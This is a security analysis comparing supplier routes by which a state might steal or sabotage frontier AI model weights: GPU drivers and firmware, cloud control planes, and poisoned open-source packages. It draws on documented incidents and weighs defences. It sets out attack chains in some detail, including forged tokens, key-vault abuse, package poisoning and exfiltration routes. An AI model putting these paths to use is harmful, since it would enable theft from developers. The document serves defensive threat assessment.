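Very few companies write drivers for the chips that train frontier models, so a state would have few vendors to study. Vendors release drivers several times a year, and customers have good reasons to install them, such as support for new chips and fixes for crashes. An attacker inside a vendor could miss one release and use the next, then remove its tampering in a later update before anyone looked for it.

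Customers also rely on chip vendors' software to keep programs apart. This separation can fail, as it could through flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. Managed AI services at every major cloud provider depend on the toolkit, according to Eclypsium's *AI is Critical Infrastructure*. Eclypsium sells hardware and firmware security products, so it has a commercial interest in raising concern about these risks. In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed a toolkit flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that could let a program escape its container and take over the host machine. The Hacker News reported in February 2025 that researchers had found a way around the fix and that NVIDIA had patched it. In April, another security firm said the original fix was incomplete. In July, NVIDIA fixed a different container escape flaw in the toolkit, also rated 9.0.

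These flaws matter most on machines shared by unrelated customers. A frontier developer that rents whole servers avoids that sharing, so an attacker would first need to get code into one of the developer's own containers, perhaps through a tampered package. The toolkit is also not a driver, though it comes from the same vendor and has similar power over the machine.

Lin and colleagues tested the boundary around the driver more directly. They used Rowhammer, an effect in which intense activity in one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. From a program with no special rights, they could read and change all the memory on an NVIDIA GPU. They extracted cryptographic keys and language-model weights. By altering one instruction in an NVIDIA software library, they cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero. They then took full control of the server,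 even though standard hardware protection limited which parts of main memory the GPU could access.

That last result is the most relevant to drivers because the takeover worked by exploiting the driver's failure to properly check data from the GPU. Lin and colleagues recommend that drivers treat all such data as untrusted. Without that change, an attacker who controls a GPU by some other means, such as through its firmware, might be able to use it to gain access to the kernel.

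The experiment used a workstation card, the RTX A6000, with error correction switched off. The researchers found two cloud providers that rent such cards with error correction off by default. But frontier developers mostly use server GPUs with a different type of memory, and nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on those GPUs when the paper appeared. The study shows that the separation between GPU and server can fail completely, but it is much weaker evidence about the chips that frontier developers use.

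A state that wanted to tamper with a driver would also have to get past the vendor's signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A machine can refuse a driver without a valid signature, so the attacker would need to steal the key or insert its changes before the vendor signs the release. Vendors guard against both, but not always successfully. In February 2022, an extortion gang whose members included teenagers took employee passwords and proprietary information from NVIDIA and put some of it online, including source code and two expired signing certificates. Criminals soon used the certificates to disguise malware as NVIDIA software. There is no sign that the gang altered a driver release, and NVIDIA has had more than four years to improve its defences, but a state could presumably have got at least as far.

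Like NVIDIA, the computer maker ASUS has lost control of its certificates. Atlantic Council's *Deep impact* describes how attackers, possibly linked to China, obtained two genuine ASUS certificates in 2018 and sent tampered updates to nearly a million machines.

Developers test new drivers before installing them on tens of thousands of chips, because a bad one can halt a training run that costs millions of dollars. But these tests mainly check for crashes, wrong results and lost speed, so a tampered driver that did nothing unusual for its first few months would probably pass. NVIDIA publishes the source code for the kernel part of its driver, so a developer that wanted more assurance could read that code and build its own copy. It couldn't do the same for the proprietary software above and below the kernel part.

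Developers also use different chips, so a tampered NVIDIA driver would not affect a Gemini training run on Google's TPUs. But an attacker trying to steal a model would only need to reach some of the machines that serve it.

### NVIDIA's denial of back doors

Some people suspect that a chip vendor has already built secret access into its chips, so an attacker wouldn't need to compromise the vendor. NVIDIA denies this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its chips contain none of the three and never will. A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely. The company was responding to suspicions that such controls already exist and to proposals that governments should require them.

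Its main argument is that any secret way in would become a single point of failure that criminals and hostile states could find and use. Its example is the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device introduced in 1993 with built-in official access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system.

NVIDIA's argument against deliberate back doors is good, and the company has a strong commercial reason to mean it, since it could lose customers all over the world if one were discovered. But NVIDIA can only vouch for what it knows about, so its denial doesn't rule out a change that an intruder or a dishonest employee made secretly. The denial also doesn't cover accidental flaws, which NVIDIA regularly announces and fixes. Outsiders can't check the denial against the full chip designs, which are secret.

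### Firmware: many suppliers and few inspections

Firmware comes from a very different set of suppliers than drivers do. Eclypsium says that a single AI server can contain components from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware. Owners update firmware much less often than drivers, partly because a failed update can leave a component unusable, so a tampered version may remain for as long as the hardware does. But an attacker that has compromised a firmware supplier and relies on updates to reach a running cluster could wait a year or more for the next one. New clusters are a better opening because their components arrive with firmware already installed.

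The management controller is the best-documented target at this level. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) explains that ordinary security software runs above the controller and may detect little of what happens inside it. Companies also tend to leave it to the hardware team rather than the security team. In a GPU cluster, thousands of these controllers may share a management network, so an intruder in one might be able to reach others.

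Such an intruder might also be able to read the server's data directly. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* alleged that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro, an American company that now builds many AI servers. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a security analysis prompted by the story, concluded that a tampered controller could potentially read and write large parts of main memory and send data out through its own network connection. AI chips have separate memory, but weights often pass through main memory when a server loads a model.

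NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* examines another company's controller firmware, which is common in data-centre servers, including some of NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 flaws and built working attacks for nine of them. From the controller, they gained access to the server's main operating system without a password. The supplier has since fixed the flaws. The researchers also found that the firmware lacked several protections long standard in modern software, which supports the view that few people had examined it closely.

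Signatures are supposed to stop anyone from replacing a controller's firmware, but in 2025 researchers bypassed them on some Supermicro boards. Supermicro had fixed an earlier flaw in how its controllers checked new firmware, and the security firm Binarly found a way past that fix. TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* reports that Binarly also found a second flaw, which defeated the root of trust, a check anchored in the hardware. Either flaw could let an attacker install altered firmware and keep control of the server. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* says that an attacker needs high privileges to exploit them, that the company has produced fixes, and that it knows of no malicious use.

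The need for high privileges would stop many criminals, but it is a smaller obstacle for a state that has already broken into the systems an operator uses to manage its servers. The state would use the flaw to stay in the cluster after somebody discovers the original break-in.

Weaknesses at this level can last more than a decade. *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (The Hacker News, July 2026) reported that researchers had found 36,872 server-management interfaces open to the internet. About two thirds of them revealed password hashes because their communication standard has a weakness that was catalogued in 2013. Nothing suggests that the servers belonged to frontier developers, which ought to keep these interfaces on private networks.

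But suppliers and cluster owners do inspect firmware and hardware. A Supermicro *Vulnerability Disclosure* from June 2026 credits the red team at CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, with helping to find another controller flaw. A red team attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses before others do. Supermicro also says it X-rays its boards and tracks its products. X-rays may reveal an extra component, but not altered code. Large operators probably inspect their firmware better than most companies do, but even they have to choose which of their dozens of suppliers to check.

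### How one state used disk firmware

The clearest evidence that a state values firmware comes from 2015, when the Russian security company Kaspersky described a set of spying tools and named the people behind them the Equation Group. Kaspersky didn't name a country, but the tools are widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. One tool could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from 12 companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Equation group*. The altered firmware survived formatting and reinstallation, and gave the attackers a hidden storage area on the disk. According to Kaspersky's *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there*, it was so hard to find because any software that checks a disk's firmware has to rely on that same firmware for the result. A Kaspersky researcher told Threatpost that very few people in the world could analyse the firmware and find the malicious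 code.

The Atlantic Council says this technique infected 500 devices, but that appears to be a mistake. The Hacker News' *NSA Planted Stuxnet-Type Malware Deep Within Hard Drives Firmware* (2015) gives 500 as the number of documented infections by the Equation Group, without limiting it to disk firmware. Kaspersky found only a few victims of the disk tool and concluded that the group probably saved it for its most valuable targets or very unusual circumstances.

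A frontier developer would surely be a valuable target, so the Equation Group case supports the idea that a state might use firmware against one. It is weaker evidence that a state would start with firmware. The group installed its disk tool from computers it had already broken into, to keep its access. No public evidence shows that the group compromised the disk makers' own updates.

Kaspersky expected the technique to remain rare, partly because every disk model is different and adapting the tool to each one takes a lot of expensive work. That work may be more worthwhile against AI clusters. A developer may run thousands of nearly identical servers, so an attacker who adapted the tool to one model of component could use it across a large part of the cluster.

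### What AI chips still cannot isolate

A chip that kept its memory closed to the rest of the server would make the driver a much less attractive target. Thiergart and colleagues set this as a goal in their draft standard. They want AI accelerators (GPUs, TPUs and similar chips) to protect weights even when an attacker controls the host, the server that the accelerator sits in. The accelerator would decide which memory the host could read, and the host couldn't overrule it. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would encrypt it again before sending it back.

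Commercial chips don't yet meet this standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, a protected area of the server's main processor, not the accelerator, controls memory isolation and code checks. Vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Current chips also don't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

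When a customer turns on NVIDIA's protection, which relies on the main processor, the driver runs inside the protected area along with the customer's operating system. This can shut out the cloud provider's hypervisor, but a tampered NVIDIA driver would already be inside. A developer could therefore use the feature to depend less on its cloud provider, but it would still depend on its chip vendor.

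If chips did meet the draft standard, the driver could no longer read the weights, and firmware would become a more important target. Thiergart and colleagues point out that firmware implements all the other protections, so an attacker who could modify it could turn off memory isolation and encryption. They propose that accelerators reject any firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, even when the attacker fully controls the host. That would block many attacks from the server, but it would make the manufacturer's signing key an even more valuable target. An attacker who altered the chip itself during manufacturing could still bypass all these protections.

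These improvements will take time because vendors have to design them into the chip before production, and software updates can't add them all later. A 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips shows one way to leave the main processor out of the trusted part of the system. For the next few years, developers will probably still use many chips that lack the full set of protections.

### Getting the weights out

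A thief who can read a model's weights still has to move them out of the data centre. IAPS describes three possible ways out: the main network, the management network and covert channels, which hide data in activity that looks like something else. A compromised driver can help to read the weights and conceal the activity on the server, but it can't stop a monitor elsewhere on the network from seeing the traffic, or create an internet connection where none exists.

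Copying a 2-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second and about six months at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues propose using separate hardware to limit outgoing traffic from the area where weights are in use. This limit would apply even if nobody noticed the theft, and an attacker who controlled every driver in the cluster couldn't raise it. The limit would do little to protect research findings, which take up far less space.

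Management controllers have their own network connections, which may make them more useful than drivers for getting data out. InfoQ and NVIDIA advise operators to isolate those connections, and a developer that follows the advice closes much of this route. None of these limits would stop a saboteur, because corrupting a model or shutting down its servers doesn't require getting data out.

A thief who controlled only a driver would probably also need access to a system that could open a network route or copy a disk to a less protected location. A cloud control plane can often do both.

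## The case for cloud control planes as the first target

An attacker who can copy a disk and open a network route may not need a driver. Someone who can issue valid credentials or change permissions in a cloud control plane can request a copy of the weights, and the cloud's own software will deliver it. The developer's security tools may find nothing, because the attacker has installed no malware on the developer's machines. In the logs, the activity will look like an administrator's routine work.

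Each big American cloud serves fewer of the five Western developers than NVIDIA does, so the case for targeting control planes first depends on how much an intruder could do there before anyone noticed.

### How a control plane decides what to allow

Suppose an engineer wants to start a training job on rented machines. She signs in to the cloud's identity service, which checks her password and usually a second proof, such as a prompt on her phone. The service then issues a token, a temporary pass that identifies her and carries a signature made with a secret signing key. Her software attaches the token to each later request so she doesn't have to reenter her password. The part of the cloud that receives a request checks the signature, looks up her account's permissions, and carries out or refuses the request. It normally records the request in a log.

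An attacker with a user's password and an approved phone prompt gets a genuine token in that user's name. An attacker with the signing key can make tokens in anyone's name without signing in, and one who can change permissions can give an ordinary account access to the model weights.

Programs have identities too. A company that buys an online backup service, for example, approves the service's application once. The application can then sign in and read the company's files without further approval. The supplier of a popular application may therefore hold working credentials for thousands of tenants, the separate areas a cloud service sets aside for its customers.

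The provider and the customer each hold part of this system.

| Part | What it does | What the provider holds | What the customer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Checks who is signing in and issues tokens | The software and servers | The list of accounts and the sign-in rules |
| Signing keys | Show that a token is genuine | The keys, in most designs | Passwords, and credentials for its own programs |
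| Permissions | Set what each account can do | The software that enforces them | The decisions about who gets which permission |
| Storage | Keeps disks and files | The hardware, and by default the encryption keys | The data, the access settings and sometimes the encryption keys |
| Logs | Record sign-ins, changes and access to data | Its own internal records | Whatever logs the provider makes available |

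An attacker who breaks into the provider's part of the control plane might reach every customer, while one who steals a customer's administrator account reaches only that customer. A compromised application supplier can expose everyone who has approved its application.

### The stolen key at Microsoft

The best-documented state attack on a provider's identity system took place in May and June 2023, when a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the email of 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, links the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

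Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand and stopped that year after the process led to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert for old keys, so this one still worked in 2023.

A consumer key should not have worked for business email. At customers' request, Microsoft had started to list its valid consumer and business keys in one place, but it hadn't properly updated the software that checked tokens against the list, so some services, including email, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key. This flaw let Storm-0558 use the consumer key it had to open essentially any mailbox worldwide in Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service.

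The group could have read almost anyone's mail but opened very few mailboxes, which is selective activation on a very large scale. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary, the US ambassador to China, a congressman on the Armed Services Committee, and three think tanks. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State travelled to Beijing. Microsoft believes the group deliberately limited itself, weighing what it wanted to collect against the chance of discovery.

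The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to individual mailbox items, and its analysts had written a rule, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. The rule had raised false alarms before, but when it produced several alerts on 16 June, the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices, and took ten days to realise that they were forging tokens. By then the intruders had been able to access some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

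Few if any of the other victims had bought the same log. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later and couldn't fully reconstruct what had happened, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed records for customers without the licence. Microsoft revoked the key in late June, and the group almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

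The Board's account does not explain how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a system's memory saved when it fails. The group could have found the dump through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of any dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the public statement until March 2024. It also couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys.

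The case is strong evidence that a state will attack a cloud provider's identity system, and that one small secret can give it enormous access. The Board reports that industry researchers connect Storm-0558 with the 2009 intrusion at Google and the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, a maker of login-code devices. If they are right, the group has been interested in identity systems for well over a decade. In early 2024, Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read sensitive corporate email and reached some source code and internal systems.

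Microsoft's mistakes are harder to generalise to other clouds. Google records each token it issues wherever it can, so a forged token would have no matching record. AWS signs each request with a narrowly limited key, and Oracle gives each customer its own pair of keys. One stolen key would probably have given an attacker much less access at any of these three providers.

### Attacks through IT suppliers

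A state can get administrative access without attacking a cloud provider. In March 2025 Microsoft warned that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, had begun to focus on IT suppliers. SecurityWeek's *China Hackers Behind US Treasury Breach Caught Targeting IT Supply Chain* describes how the group used stolen passwords and API keys (credentials for programs) to break into companies that manage other organisations' computers, then moved on to their customers. CPO Magazine reports that the group also took over applications that served many customers, and read email where an application had permission to. Its victims included technology companies and state and local governments. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Warns of Chinese Hackers Spying on Cloud Technology* (2025) reports that it was looking for information on US government policy and law enforcement.

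Security Magazine's *A Chinese espionage group is targeting the IT supply chain* notes that Microsoft had not seen Silk Typhoon attack its cloud services directly. The campaign supports the view that states value administrative access, but it also suggests that a smaller supplier may be an easier way to get it than the cloud provider itself. Microsoft's observation isn't conclusive, because the company also hadn't detected Storm-0558 until a customer alerted it.

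A similar attack took place in October 2026. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) blames Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government, for a compromise at ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the group used stolen credentials for ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which customers had already given access to their Microsoft 365 systems. ConnectWise shut down several services in response.

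The group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Some reports, such as IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), exaggerate the damage by saying it reached that many. Microsoft says most of the group's targeting failed. In several cases, though, the group went from choosing a target to holding privileged cloud access in under three hours.

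The attack was also very noisy, with 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which no legitimate administrator makes. Valid credentials therefore hide an intruder only if the intruder uses them with some restraint.

*Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026) describes another campaign, reported in November, that used valid credentials to reach the clients of IT providers. (Entra ID is Microsoft's identity service for businesses.) Criminals as well as spies use such methods. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that an extortion gang had abused trusted connections between applications to copy customer records and evaded conventional checks on sign-ins.

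State attackers' interest in the cloud seems to be growing quickly. State-linked intrusions into cloud environments rose 266% in 2025, while cloud intrusions of all kinds rose 37%, according to CrowdStrike figures reported by eWeek. But without the starting numbers, these figures don't show whether states now attack clouds more often than other targets.

### From email to AI clusters

These cases mostly involve email and office files, which may contain research findings but are unlikely to contain model weights. The Board found that Storm-0558's key could also have opened some other applications that used Microsoft's identity service, but Microsoft was confident that the group had entered only Exchange Online. There is no public case of a state moving from a developer's email to the cluster that holds its weights.

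The closest documented case is an intrusion that Microsoft (2026) described in May and did not attribute to any government. A group it calls Storm-2949 tricked employees of one organisation, including IT staff and senior leaders, into approving password resets. The group downloaded thousands of office files and looked for documents about remote access. Some of the compromised accounts had privileged roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud for renting machines and storage, so the group could move on to the systems that ran the organisation's services.

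At first the group couldn't get into the main application it wanted, probably because of network restrictions. But one account had owner rights over a key vault, which stores passwords and other secrets. In four minutes the group changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets, which Microsoft believes included credentials for the main application. It also changed network rules to let itself into a database and storage accounts, and downloaded data from storage over several days. Afterwards it deleted the altered database rules, apparently to hide what it had done.

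This is close to what a thief of model weights would need to do. Storm-2949 got its most valuable data through ordinary administrative features, without controlling a driver or the hypervisor. It also installed remote-access software on some virtual machines and tried to weaken their antivirus protection, but it got little of value from those machines.

The case also shows that limited permissions can stop such an intruder. Storm-2949 tried to add its own credentials to an application identity, which would have preserved its access after the organisation recovered the stolen accounts. It also tried to read the vault through a virtual machine's identity. Both attempts failed because the accounts or machines it controlled lacked the necessary permissions. A careful frontier developer could go further, for example by giving the few people who administer its weights separate accounts and devices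 that they never use for email. A thief who took over a researcher's mailbox would then need another way into the cluster.

A provider-level compromise would avoid many of these obstacles. Large AI clusters often have their own login and job-scheduling systems, so a cloud administrator can't necessarily log in to a training machine. But the provider can usually reinstall that machine, attach its disks to another one or change what it can connect to. An intruder with the provider's authority could do the same.

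### Customer-held keys and other limits

Cloud storage normally encrypts data with keys that the provider manages, which protects the data if somebody steals a disk. This does little against an attacker with a valid token and the right permissions, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone who has both.

A developer can instead keep a master key in its own hardware, outside the cloud. The storage service encrypts each file with a separate data key, and the master key encrypts that data key. To read the file, the service has to send the encrypted data key to the developer's hardware, which can decrypt it or reject the request. An attacker who broke into the provider and copied the stored weights couldn't read them.

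Customers also use a weaker arrangement, in which they control a master key's settings but the provider's key service stores the key. An intruder with enough authority may be able to change those settings, much as Storm-2949 did with the vault's. Even with the stronger arrangement, the developer's hardware has to unlock the weights for the machines that run the model. An attacker who can run commands on one of those machines, or impersonate it, may get the weights in readable form. Customer-held keys are therefore a good defence for stored copies of a model but a much weaker one for a copy in use.

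Confidential computing, which uses the processor to keep a program's memory closed to the cloud provider, can protect a copy of the weights while it is in use. Before the developer's hardware releases a key, it can require an attestation, a statement signed by the chip that shows what software the machine is running. If an attacker used the control plane to start a new machine and attach a copy of the weights, that machine would fail the check. But an attacker with the developer's administrative authority might be able to change the approved software or the list of what is approved, so the protection is weaker against them than against an intruder at the provider.

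Inside a public cloud, a network boundary is often a setting that an intruder with the right permissions can change. A training cluster with its own control plane, which staff can use only from inside the facility, is much safer because an intruder in the public cloud has no way to send it commands. Serving is harder to isolate because customers need to send requests to the models over the internet, often through a public cloud, and the machines that answer them need the weights.

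These defences also protect mainly against theft. An intruder in the control plane could still switch off machines or delete stored data without decrypting anything, and the damage would depend on how good the developer's backups were.

### How well the providers defend themselves

The main objection to ranking control planes first is that the big cloud companies are among the best-defended targets in the industry. They employ large security teams, see attacks on many customers at once and can fix their services without waiting for customers to install anything. A state with a limited budget might reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer defenders, as Silk Typhoon apparently did.

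But size doesn't guarantee good security. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the 2023 intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), written by a member of the panel, reports that Microsoft has since made significant efforts to replace outdated technology and improve its basic security. Even so, in July 2026 Microsoft introduced a flaw into a service that monitors customers' identity systems and didn't find it until 9 November, according to *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026). Attackers used the flaw to read basic information about customers' tenants and the email addresses of their administrators.

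The access was read-only, so it was far less serious than losing a signing key. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, says the affected organisations face a higher risk of phishing. A list of administrators would help anyone planning an intrusion like Storm-2949's.

Defenders also have much better records of activity in a control plane than in a driver or firmware. The US cybersecurity agency CISA concluded that Storm-0558 could not have avoided leaving entries in the log that the State Department was monitoring. Microsoft's security software raised several alerts during the Storm-2949 intrusion, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in reporting this. Frontier developers can afford detailed logs and people to read them, so they would probably catch a careless intruder quickly.

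When a careful intruder is inside the provider, the customer sees only part of the evidence. In 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and the logs it gave customers didn't show how the forged tokens were related to one another. Microsoft's own records were also too incomplete to show when or how the signing key had left the company. The Board recommended that providers log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. A provider that does this is a considerably less attractive target.

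Using several clouds limits what an attacker gains from any one of them. As with using several kinds of chip, it protects a developer better against a shutdown than against theft. The clouds may also be linked, because companies often have their staff sign in to all of them through a single identity service, so that they can close one account when somebody leaves. An attacker who controlled that service might be able to enter all the clouds at once.

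Public statements don't show which identity services the five developers use, so a company such as Microsoft may handle employee sign-ins for more of them than it rents machines to. An attacker might also be able to bypass the identity service by stealing a developer's cloud credentials through a poisoned software package.

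## The case for open-source packages and developer services as the first target

A state that can break into a developer's systems with few resources has little reason to use more. Tampering with an open-source package takes about as few resources as any attack on a supplier. Criminals and North Korean hackers both did it repeatedly in 2026, and their code reached OpenAI at least twice. There is no comparable public case of anyone reaching a frontier developer through a tampered chip driver or a cloud provider's control plane.

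Packages and developer services also hold credentials for other systems, or give access to them. If a password stolen through a package opens a cloud control plane, the attacker doesn't have to choose between the two. On this view, a sensible attacker would start with an engineer's laptop, even though the other suppliers may well be more valuable.

### Frameworks, small packages and hosted services

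Open-source packages differ a lot in what they would give an attacker. A tampered copy of a core framework such as PyTorch or JAX could read a model's weights without a password. But large technology companies pay engineers to work on these frameworks, and many outsiders read the changes. Developers also tend to test a new version before using it in a long training run, because even a harmless change can affect the results.

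Small general-purpose packages do minor jobs, such as fetching data from a website or colouring the text in an engineer's terminal. They may have only one or two maintainers, often volunteers. Most of these packages have no reason to be on a machine that holds model weights, but they are widespread on engineers' laptops and in the automated systems that build software because thousands of other packages depend on them.

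A framework depends on smaller packages, so it can be exposed even if its own code is sound. In December 2022, an outsider published a malicious package with the same name as one that PyTorch's nightly test versions required. For about five days, people who installed those versions on Linux could get the malicious package. Reinhardt reports in *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* that one of the 2026 attacks hit PyTorch Lightning, a library that many researchers use on top of PyTorch. There is no public sign that anyone tampered with a release of PyTorch itself or JAX that year.

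Customers can't inspect the software behind a hosted service, which the supplier runs and can change at any time. A developer can read a suspicious package and delay or refuse it, but can't do the same with a new version of GitHub. However, a large hosted service has a professional security team, unlike a package maintained by two volunteers.

### From a poisoned package to private code

An attacker must first find a way to publish a new version of a package that people already trust. It may deceive the package's maintainer or steal credentials from the automated system that builds the releases. Engineers' machines then download the new version during normal work, since many projects accept whichever version is newest. An engineer may never have heard of the package, because it was installed only as a dependency of another package.

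A tampered package runs with the permissions of the engineer or automated job that installed it, which are far narrower than a driver's. But laptops and build systems hold credentials for code hosts, clouds and package registries (the sites that distribute packages). The package copies any it finds and sends them to the attacker, who can then sign in from another machine. After that, wiping the laptop doesn't help, and the victim has to find and replace every credential the laptop could reach.

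With a working credential for a code host, the attacker can copy private repositories, which store a project's code and its history. Repositories often contain further credentials, left there by mistake or for convenience. If the stolen account has permission to change code, the attacker can also alter it. And if the victim publishes packages of its own, the attacker can poison those to reach a new set of victims.

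Grafana Labs, which makes widely used monitoring software, went through most of these steps in May 2026. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that malicious code from TanStack, a family of packages for building web applications, ran on the company's build machines on the evening of 11 May and leaked credentials. The company replaced all the credentials it believed were affected, but it missed one. Two and a half days later, an intruder used that credential to make a malicious change to some code, and about six hours after that began copying repositories. The intruder eventually took all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

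The intruder had much less success beyond the code host. Grafana Labs found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems, which run its live service. It reversed the intruder's code changes. The security firm Mandiant searched the company's logs and found no tampering in Grafana Labs' public repositories or in the code it delivers to users. Grafana Labs still had to scan 1,200 repositories and audit 280 connected applications to be confident of this.

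### What such attacks cost

In a traditional supply-chain compromise, an attacker alters a supplier's own source code or its system for delivering updates. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), who set out Google's view in *Batten Down Your Packages* in July, found that tampering with open-source packages gives an attacker the same efficiency, scale and initial secrecy, but typically takes "significantly less planning and resources". They expect attackers to copy the big campaigns of 2025 and early 2026, and the number of attacks to keep growing.

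They also cite figures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, showing a 1,444% rise in identified malicious packages from 2024 to 2025. The figure is a better measure of how easy it is to publish malicious packages than of how much harm they do. It depends partly on how hard people look for them, and one person can upload thousands of packages that almost nobody installs.

Arrests linked to TeamPCP, a group that ran some of the largest campaigns of early 2026, give a better idea of the resources these attacks require. According to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*, Australian authorities charged two men, aged 21 and 23. Police estimate that the group may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stolen over 500,000 credentials. The charges are allegations, and the group may have had other members. But if the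 police are roughly right, the group would probably rank no higher than OC3 on RAND's scale, one level below a leading state's standard operation.

Attacks that take little effort can also make up for poor odds, because an attacker can repeat them. If each poisoned package had a 5% chance of giving an attacker a useful credential at one particular developer, 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). The 5% is only an illustration, and real attempts aren't independent, because defenders learn from each one. Still, an attacker that can make 20 attempts can tolerate a much lower success rate than one that has spent years preparing a single tampered driver.

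Instead of attacking a package itself, a state could buy credentials that criminals have already stolen. Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP sold stolen credentials or worked with extortion gangs to make money from them. If an intelligence service bought a frontier developer's credentials through an intermediary, the developer would probably blame criminals for the theft. There is no public evidence that a government has done this, but it would be hard to detect.

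Attacking through packages may be getting harder. In July 2026, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, which removes one common way for malicious code to start. PyPI, the main registry for Python, began to reject new files for any release more than 14 days old. GitHub's tool for suggesting updates now waits three days before proposing a new version, and people often report malicious versions within that time. Some packages were already hard to compromise. The attacker behind the 2024 back door in xz Utils, a component of many Linux systems, spent years earning the maintainer's trust.

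### The North Korean attacks

The main incidents of 2026 involved both states and criminals, and several attackers remain unidentified.

| Date in 2026 | Tampered product | Attacker | Furthest known effect on an AI developer or its suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | LiteLLM | TeamPCP, a criminal group | Breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to several frontier developers |
| 31 March | axios | North Korean state group | Malicious code ran in OpenAI's process for signing Mac applications |
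| 11 May | TanStack and other packages | Unnamed, apparently criminals | Credentials stolen from OpenAI through two employees' devices |
| 18 May (discovery) | Nx Console, an add-on for a code editor | Unnamed | About 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories copied |
| June | Mastra | North Korean state group | None known |
| 21 October | LiteLLM | Unidentified, apparently criminals | None confirmed |

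The attack on axios, a package that programs use to fetch data over the internet, is the most important of these for assessing state attackers. Vanderlee and Carrera attribute it to a North Korean group. The hackers deceived a maintainer, took over that person's account and published versions that installed a back door. The malicious versions were online for less than three hours, but axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and tens of thousands of other packages depend on it. Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

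Those downloads included one by OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated process for signing its Mac applications, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, fetched the malicious version and ran it. The process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the hackers probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but it replaced the certificate anyway. OpenAI had set up the process to accept a changing version of a component instead of a fixed one, and had set no minimum age for new packages.

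A state group's code therefore ran inside a frontier developer's software build process without a zero-day or a tampered driver. But nothing suggests the group was targeting OpenAI. It published the malicious package publicly, and OpenAI was one of the many organisations that installed it.

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links the same group, with medium confidence, to four compromises of this kind. The first, in March 2025, affected typo-crypto, a package that few people downloaded, and Amazon thinks it was a test. In September 2025 the group tampered with two very popular packages, debug and chalk. The cloud security firm Wiz found that this affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. The attack on axios followed six months later.

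The group attacked again in June 2026, targeting Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI applications and agents. It took over one maintainer's account and used it to poison more than 140 packages. Microsoft attributed the attack to the group with high confidence (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*). Although Mastra is an AI tool, the malware searched for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, which suggests a financial motive. Amazon judges that the group's earlier attacks were financially motivated too.

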